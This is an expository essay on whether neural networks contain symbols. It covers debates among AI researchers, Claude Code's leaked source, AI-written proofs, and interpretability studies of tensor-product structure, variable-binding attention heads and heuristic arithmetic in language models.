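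Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. One likely reason is that networks learn through many small adjustments, whereas a symbol is either present or absent, which makes it hard to learn this way, like a threshold in a decision tree. If this is his objection, it concerns how to build such systems and doesn't show that a trained network contains no symbols or that it can't work with a symbolic program.

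Not all researchers share Sutton's and LeCun's views. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of members said that neural networks alone won't reach human-level intelligence. This is only evidence of expert opinion at the time. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers the argument a distraction and says she will use anything that makes her robots better.

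### The view that intelligence begins with action

A third group doubts that thinking consists mainly of representing the world, whether in written symbols or in a network's activations. In *LLMs and the ZPD*, Wallis (2026) traces this view to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, and holds that meaning lies in the relation between an agent and its surroundings.

Wallis illustrates the idea with a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a maze. The robot has a few built-in behaviours, such as going west or eating, and a memory of which ones were possible and which it chose. It has no map and no stated goal. When eating becomes a priority, it recalls a past sequence that ended in eating, such as north, west, north, east, and takes the next step in that sequence. Wallis calls this a form of autocomplete and thinks animals and infants act in much the same way.

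He makes a similar claim about language models. A model that plays chess may be completing the record of a good game without representing any pieces. A model that recommends glue on pizza is performing the social practice of convincing someone, whether or not what it says is true.

Wallis says adults can also think with symbols, and that this kind of thinking is more powerful. Following Vygotsky, he believes children learn it by interacting with adults, and he thinks language models would also have to learn it. On this view too, full human intelligence may need symbols, but they come from a culture and are a late addition to an intelligence that works without them.

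The evidence for this view is weak. The robot comes from an unpublished simulation, and navigating a small maze requires far less than general intelligence. Wallis's account of language models is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in which replacing an unspoken "spider" with "ant" inside Claude changed the number of legs in its answer. That result suggests the model was using something that stood for the animal.

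Even the robot is a disputed case. Its memory consists of tokens such as *Wwex*, which records that it went west when it could also have gone east or eaten. Wallis says these aren't symbolic representations because they don't refer to things in the world and can't be true or false. But the tokens are discrete and reusable, and the robot's behaviour depends on them, which is close to what Newell and Simon meant by designation.

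### Claude Code

Claude Code is a program from Anthropic that uses a language model to write and edit software. In April 2026, after its source code leaked, Marcus called it the biggest advance in AI since the language model and a "massive vindication" of his views. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he points to a central file of 3,167 lines, much of which is one large IF-THEN structure with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He says the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised it at once, and that Claude Code is better because it is neuro-symbolic, not because of scaling.

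Some readers disagreed. One commenter on Marcus's post said that the surrounding code mostly constrains an unpredictable model and gives it no stable picture of the software it is writing. In a 2025 forum thread started by NotInOurNames, another commenter said that a Python interpreter isn't part of the machine that learns, adding that they used Python too and didn't think this made them symbolic. A third complained that Marcus had once called language models the wrong approach and now counted a language model with a code interpreter as a success for his side.

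The leaked code shows that Anthropic's engineers found conventional programming useful, but not that this programming is why Claude Code works well. Testing that would require running the same model with and without the surrounding code, and running older and newer models with the same code. Marcus's post reports no such comparison. IF-THEN statements are also in almost all software, including the web pages where people use chatbots. If they are enough to make a system neuro-symbolic, almost every AI product would qualify, and one product's success would be little evidence for the theory.

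The objection that code is only a tool also has limits. When a model writes a Python program to add up 10,000 invoices, the interpreter that runs the program does the adding. Researchers can leave out the interpreter when they study how the model thinks, just as a psychologist studying mental arithmetic would take away the calculator, but they have to include it when they study what the whole system can do.

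It may help to distinguish outside code that does some of the reasoning, such as an interpreter that computes part of the answer, from code that only checks permissions or formats the output. Belle and Marcus mention in a footnote that researchers disagree about whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. They don't settle the question, although the Claude Code argument depends on the answer.

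Marcus himself says the program still makes plenty of mistakes, and in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* he describes the neuro-symbolic approach as a starting point, not a panacea.

### Mathematical proofs with and without a proof checker

Mathematics is a better test because outside symbolic programs have a clear job there and can be removed. Google DeepMind's 2024 systems relied heavily on them. In AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind called neuro-symbolic, a language model and a symbolic deduction engine found proofs together. In AlphaProof, a language model guided a search through formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Both did well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students.

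In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported gold-medal scores on that year's Olympiad problems from models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. These results are strong evidence that a model doesn't need to use a formal proof system while working on mathematics at this level. They aren't evidence against the need for symbols in general, because the models wrote long arguments in words and formulas, which are symbols, and had learned from texts full of them.

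Lean has checked some of the results in the mathematical manuscripts that AI systems produced in 2026, but not others. When the check happens after the model has found its proof, it contributes nothing to the discovery, but it gives other people a reason to trust the result without relying on the model. They still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the prose claim, just as users of a planning model drafted by GPT-4 had to confirm that it matched its English description. If an AI system instead uses Lean's error messages to repair its proof, Lean is part of the reasoning again.

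Formal proof helped the 2024 systems find their answers, but some later work uses it to certify answers found by other means. This change favours Sutton's view on how to build a capable system, but it also favours the views of Belle and Marcus on guarantees, because a prose proof of a new result can contain an error that nobody notices.

### How the definition decides the verdict

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the systems have symbols inside. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the loosest kind in Kautz's classification as requiring only that the input and output be symbols, so it includes any ordinary language model. A stricter definition excludes the same model, as the table shows for systems at run time.

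| What counts as symbols inside | Model that writes proofs in prose | AlphaProof | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any digital signal | yes | yes | yes |
| Text that the system writes and then uses | yes | yes | yes |
| A conventional program that does part of the reasoning | no | yes | yes, when it runs code to get an answer |
| Reusable, structured states in the network itself | disputed | disputed | disputed |

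Under the first definition, general intelligence in a digital computer needs symbols, but only because everything in a digital computer needs them. Under the second, no current system is a good counterexample to the claim that general intelligence needs symbols, because the most capable systems write out their reasoning. A model that reasoned in vectors could become a counterexample. Under the third, the prose proofs of 2025 show that at least one demanding kind of reasoning is possible without symbols.

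Marcus usually argues from the third definition and Fodor and Pylyshyn from the fourth, so Claude Code could support his position without supporting theirs. A language model with no tools could also support their position and weaken his, if its activations turned out to have the structure they described. A product's source code or a competition score can't show whether the activations have that structure, because neither reveals the network's internal states.

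## Symbolic structure found inside neural networks

Researchers can test whether a network's activations contain structured symbols. They guess the structure, encode it as a list of numbers, replace the network's activations with those numbers, and check whether the network behaves the same. They first need an account of how a list of numbers can encode a structure.

### The binding problem

If a network encodes each word as a vector and each sentence as the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, because order doesn't affect a sum. The vector records which words are present but not who is chasing whom. Cognitive scientists call the task of linking each element to its place the binding problem. It also arises for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and for "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

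One solution is to have a separate vector for every combination of word and position, such as *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object*. But nothing would connect those two vectors, which was Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint in their argument from systematicity. This solution would also be wasteful, since 300 words and 12 positions would require 3,600 vectors.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described the tensor product representation, a way to encode a structure by combining vectors for its parts. Each element, or filler, and each position, or role, has its own vector, so 300 words and 12 positions need only 312 vectors. Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a grid of numbers called a matrix. The sum of the matrices for all the pairs encodes the whole structure.

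The letters A and B can be written as the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the roles "first" and "second" as the same two vectors. Binding A to "first" gives a matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Binding B to "second" puts the 1 in the bottom right corner. The sum of the two matrices is the code for AB.

| Sequence | Code from plain addition | Top row of matrix | Bottom row of matrix |
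|---|---|---|---|
| AB | (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| BA | (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In this example, multiplying the matrix by a role's vector recovers the filler. For "first", this gives the left column, which is (1, 0) in the code for AB, meaning A, and (0, 1) in the code for BA, meaning B. This simple method works because the two role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Other role vectors also allow exact recovery as long as none is a weighted sum of the others, but the calculation is less direct.

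A trained network is unlikely to store anything so tidy. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore allow for a final step that mixes and shifts the numbers:

code = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*,

where *f* is a filler's vector, *r* is a role's vector, ⊗ is the multiplication described above, and *W* and *b* are the same for every input. After this step, a person looking at the numbers may see no pattern in them, but a network can easily undo the mixing.

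### Replacing a network's code with a formula

McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to test whether a network's codes have this form. Their first example is a small network that reverses lists of letters, such as Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, turns the list into a single vector. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector. DISCOVER then works as follows:

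1. The researchers choose the fillers, which here are the letters, and a candidate set of roles.
2. A program adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's codes are as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. The researchers give the formula's codes to the decoder and count how often it still writes the whole reversed list correctly.

When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in each of ten separately trained networks. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role, which amounts to plain addition, also worked poorly.

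The failures show that the formula can't fit just anything. Its successes also don't come merely from having more numbers to adjust, since a set of 729 roles that identified each letter's place by its two neighbours did worse than the 21 roles based on position. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant, the formula without positions worked well.

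They repeated the test with three tasks and four kinds of network. Positions counted from both ends gave average scores above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other.

### Full stops in seven language models

A language model doesn't compress its input into one vector, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose a vector that might contain information about the whole sentence. They chose the one for the full stop, the first point at which the model has read every word. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then tested whether that network could also reconstruct it from DISCOVER's version of the vector.

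They did this with seven openly available language models. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", reconstruction was perfect from both the real vectors and the formula's vectors. For lists of nouns and sentences with more varied grammar, reconstruction from the real vectors was imperfect, but the formula's vectors were again a close substitute.

For the varied sentences, roles based on word order fitted considerably better than roles based on grammar. The vector for a full stop seems to record mainly that "poet" was the fifth word, and less that it was the object of the verb, so this part of the language model does not seem to store sentences as grammatical trees.

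The formula's vectors often worked better than the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the separate network reconstructed 71% of the varied sentences from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has the structure only approximately and that the formula supplies a clean version of it. This is plausible, but the formula also has an advantage because it builds its vectors from the true words and positions. If the model's vector no longer contains a word by the end of the sentence, the formula's vector still does. A high score therefore shows that the separate network can use the formula's vectors, not that the model's vectors contain all the same information.

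These tests also leave open whether the language models ever use the structure, since a separately trained network did the reading.

### Six tasks and the edit that moves an adjective

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. While the model was working, they replaced its vectors for the varying part of each input, in all 25 layers, and then let it write its answer.

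The best roles described each word's place in the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called *x*". The formula also had to let each word's vector carry information about all the earlier words. With these roles, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. Its normal accuracy was 76% for syllogisms and at least 94% for the other tasks. The comparison counts correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the model made the same mistakes with the formula as without it.

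Stronger evidence comes from changing one part of the structure. Suppose the input is "The spy helped the clever poet." The researchers subtract the formula's code for "clever" as an adjective describing the object and add its code for "clever" as an adjective describing the subject. If GPT-OSS relies on this structure, it should respond as if the input were "The clever spy helped the poet."

When the task was to put sentences into the present tense, moving an adjective in this way produced the expected answer 98.0% of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 95.8% of the time, although the model sometimes had to change a verb from singular to plural to match its new subject. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

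When the researchers edited only a word's own vectors, they could still replace it with another word almost as well, but they often failed to move it to a new position. A word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly in its own vectors, while its place in the structure is spread across other words' vectors too.

Another test checked whether *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* might be unrelated codes. McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when fitting the formula, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained them. If the network's codes for those combinations had nothing in common with its other codes, the formula could match letters to positions only by chance, which with three such letters means being right one time in six (1/3!). It did much better than chance for almost every network, though the exceptions included GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

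### How close this comes to symbols

These results largely meet the standard that a network's states should contain recurring parts and that its behaviour should depend on how those parts are combined. McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's older proposal that networks closely approximate symbol systems rather than fully implement them. The failed edits are some evidence for this, although a formula that fitted imperfectly would also produce failures. Griffiths and colleagues point out that deciding whether one system implements another takes philosophical work as well as better measurements.

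Structured codes also don't guarantee systematic behaviour. In earlier research, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may form well-structured codes only for combinations that appear in its training data. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn were too quick to assume that systematic thought follows naturally from representations with parts.

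The method has other limits. The researchers have to supply the candidate roles, and a rich set can imitate a simpler one. For example, positions counted from both ends would fit perfectly even if a network counted only from the left. A good fit shows that the network has some such structure, but not exactly which one. DISCOVER also describes the codes a network ends up with, not the computation that produces them. Finally, a short conventional program could solve any of the tasks tested, so the results may not carry over to holding a conversation or judging an argument.

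Smolensky is himself one of the paper's four authors, which is a reason to want replications by people with less attachment to the theory.

### Variables in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence about the computation in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, puzzles such as "dog cat dog, sun tea sun, map pen". The pattern is ABA, so the next word should be "map". Other puzzles used the pattern ABB. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on which words usually go together, yet it was right 95% of the time.

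They traced the answer to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another:

- The first group, in the early layers, compares the words in each example. The third word in "dog cat dog" repeats the first, so these heads mark it as an A.
- The second group works out from the marks that the next item should also be an A.
- The third group looks up which word is the A in the unfinished example and finds "map".

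This resembles how a program uses a variable, storing "map" under the name *x* and later asking for the value of *x*.

To test the first two steps, Yang and colleagues compared examples like "dog cat dog" and "cat dog dog". Both end in the same word, but that word is A in the first pattern and B in the second. Copying the heads' output from one context into the other shifted the model's answer towards the other pattern, so the output must contain information about the word's role, not just the word itself. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. They had to disable nearly all the unimportant heads in the same layers to do as much damage. Each test used only about 20 prompts.

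The heads' output also contains traces of the particular words, so the marks aren't purely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the subject matter of a problem affects how well language models reason about it, as it does for people.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same kind of puzzle to find out when such marks appear. As a test, they subtracted the average internal state for one pattern, added the average for a second, and counted how often the answer changed to match the second pattern. Webb also worked on the earlier study.

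| Training data | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 100 different words, 2 patterns | 5% |
| 100 different words, 10 patterns | 95% |
| 500 or more different words, 2 patterns | close to 100% |

Every network in the table had reached 95% accuracy on new puzzles when it was measured. The network in the first row had therefore learned to solve the puzzles without relying on this kind of mark, though it developed one after much longer training. So networks can be equally systematic on a test but work differently inside, which is a problem for any argument that infers symbols from behaviour alone.

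A low flip rate could also mean that a network represents the pattern in some other form, but Li and Webb found a difference in behaviour too. They trained some networks on puzzles in which each word appeared only as an A or only as a B. The networks trained with 100 words failed when the words changed places, so they had probably learned facts about particular words. Those trained with 10,000 words passed the same test.

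The kind of network mattered much less than the data. A plain network without attention heads reached a 100% flip rate in all five runs. The standard network with attention heads developed only the first of the three groups that Yang and colleagues found, and then applied the pattern by a different method. How the plain network represents and applies the pattern is still unknown.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

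Arithmetic is a natural place to look for symbolic reasoning, since schoolchildren learn it as a procedure for manipulating digits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama3-8B, a smaller model in the same family, does arithmetic in a much less orderly way.

Their running example was 226 − 68. One unit in the network becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other units respond to different patterns, such as an even first number or an answer that leaves a certain remainder. Each rule is too weak to settle the answer, but together they can be enough. Suppose one rule favours 150 to 180, another favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also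 satisfies the third. (The second and third rules are invented for this example.)

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 units in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance, and the researchers matched 91% of these units to a simple rule. When they disabled all the units for one rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, more than it fell on other problems. They acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, so their account may partly reflect the patterns people find easy to recognise. The model receives a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes the digit-by-digit method taught in school harder to use.

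Other researchers have found more organised methods. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that language models place numbers along a helix, a curve that winds around a circle as it climbs, and add them by combining their positions. This is somewhat like turning the hand of a ten-hour clock, where turning it by 7 and then by 5 leaves it at 2, the last digit of 12. The method is a proper algorithm, but it uses continuous angles rather than discrete signs. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers still don't have a unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

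The partial rules may be more general than they first appeared. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that in three Llama models, many of the same units take part whether a problem is written as a sum, a story or a line of Python. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these units' activity from the successful attempt corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come from how the shared units are activated, not from separate machinery for each format. However, these units help produce the answer, so copying their activity may simply supply the right answer. That would still show that the formats share a code for answers, but it would be weaker evidence about why the model failed.

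This evidence may be compatible with the work on tensor products. To evaluate 7 + −6 × 3, a model has to keep track of which number is where and then calculate. McCoy and colleagues studied how a model stores the expression, while Nikankin and colleagues studied how a model calculates the answer. A model could store the problem in a structured form and still calculate the answer with a collection of rough rules. Since the two groups used different models, nobody has shown that a single model does both.

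### What a user would still need

The Jacobian lens lists concepts inside a model but doesn't show how they are related. A formula with roles and fillers can show this, for example by recording that "clever" describes the spy and not the poet. But it can do so only because the researchers already know which words and relations to look for, whereas the lens can find words nobody expected.

To turn such a formula into an explanation, researchers would have to name the fitted roles, and those names can mislead. Readers would understand a description of the vector for a full stop in terms of subjects and objects, but it would fit the model less well than one in terms of word order. Researchers would therefore have to test each name against the network's behaviour, as they do for the concepts in a bottleneck model, and coin a new word where the best-fitting role matched no human concept.

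Even an accurate description of what a model has stored doesn't explain why it made a decision. Someone who asks why an assistant rejected a job application wants to know which fact made the difference, not the grammatical position of every word. Researchers could look for that fact by editing one filler at a time in the network, such as the applicant's years of experience, and seeing whether the decision changes. But a person without access to the network can do much the same by editing the application and submitting it again. Editing the network is more useful for intermediate conclusions that don't appear in the text, but McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to representations of the input.

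Some answers would also be hard to explain in words, even if the labels fitted well. If a model subtracts by adding up hundreds of small effects that each favor certain answers, a full and faithful explanation of why it wrote 158 would be a long list of those effects. Ordinary column subtraction would be more useful to a teacher checking the result, although the model never used it.

As a way to give a network advice, these edits are precise but temporary. Moving "clever" from the poet to the spy changes how the model handles one sentence, but a rule such as "never touch the skull" has to apply to every future situation and relate an action to a condition. The tensor product formalism can represent nested structures, so it could in principle encode such a rule, but McCoy and colleagues tested only simple fillers and roles. Someone would still have to find where a network stores its rules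 for acting, if they are in one place at all, and check that writing a rule there changes the network's behavior.
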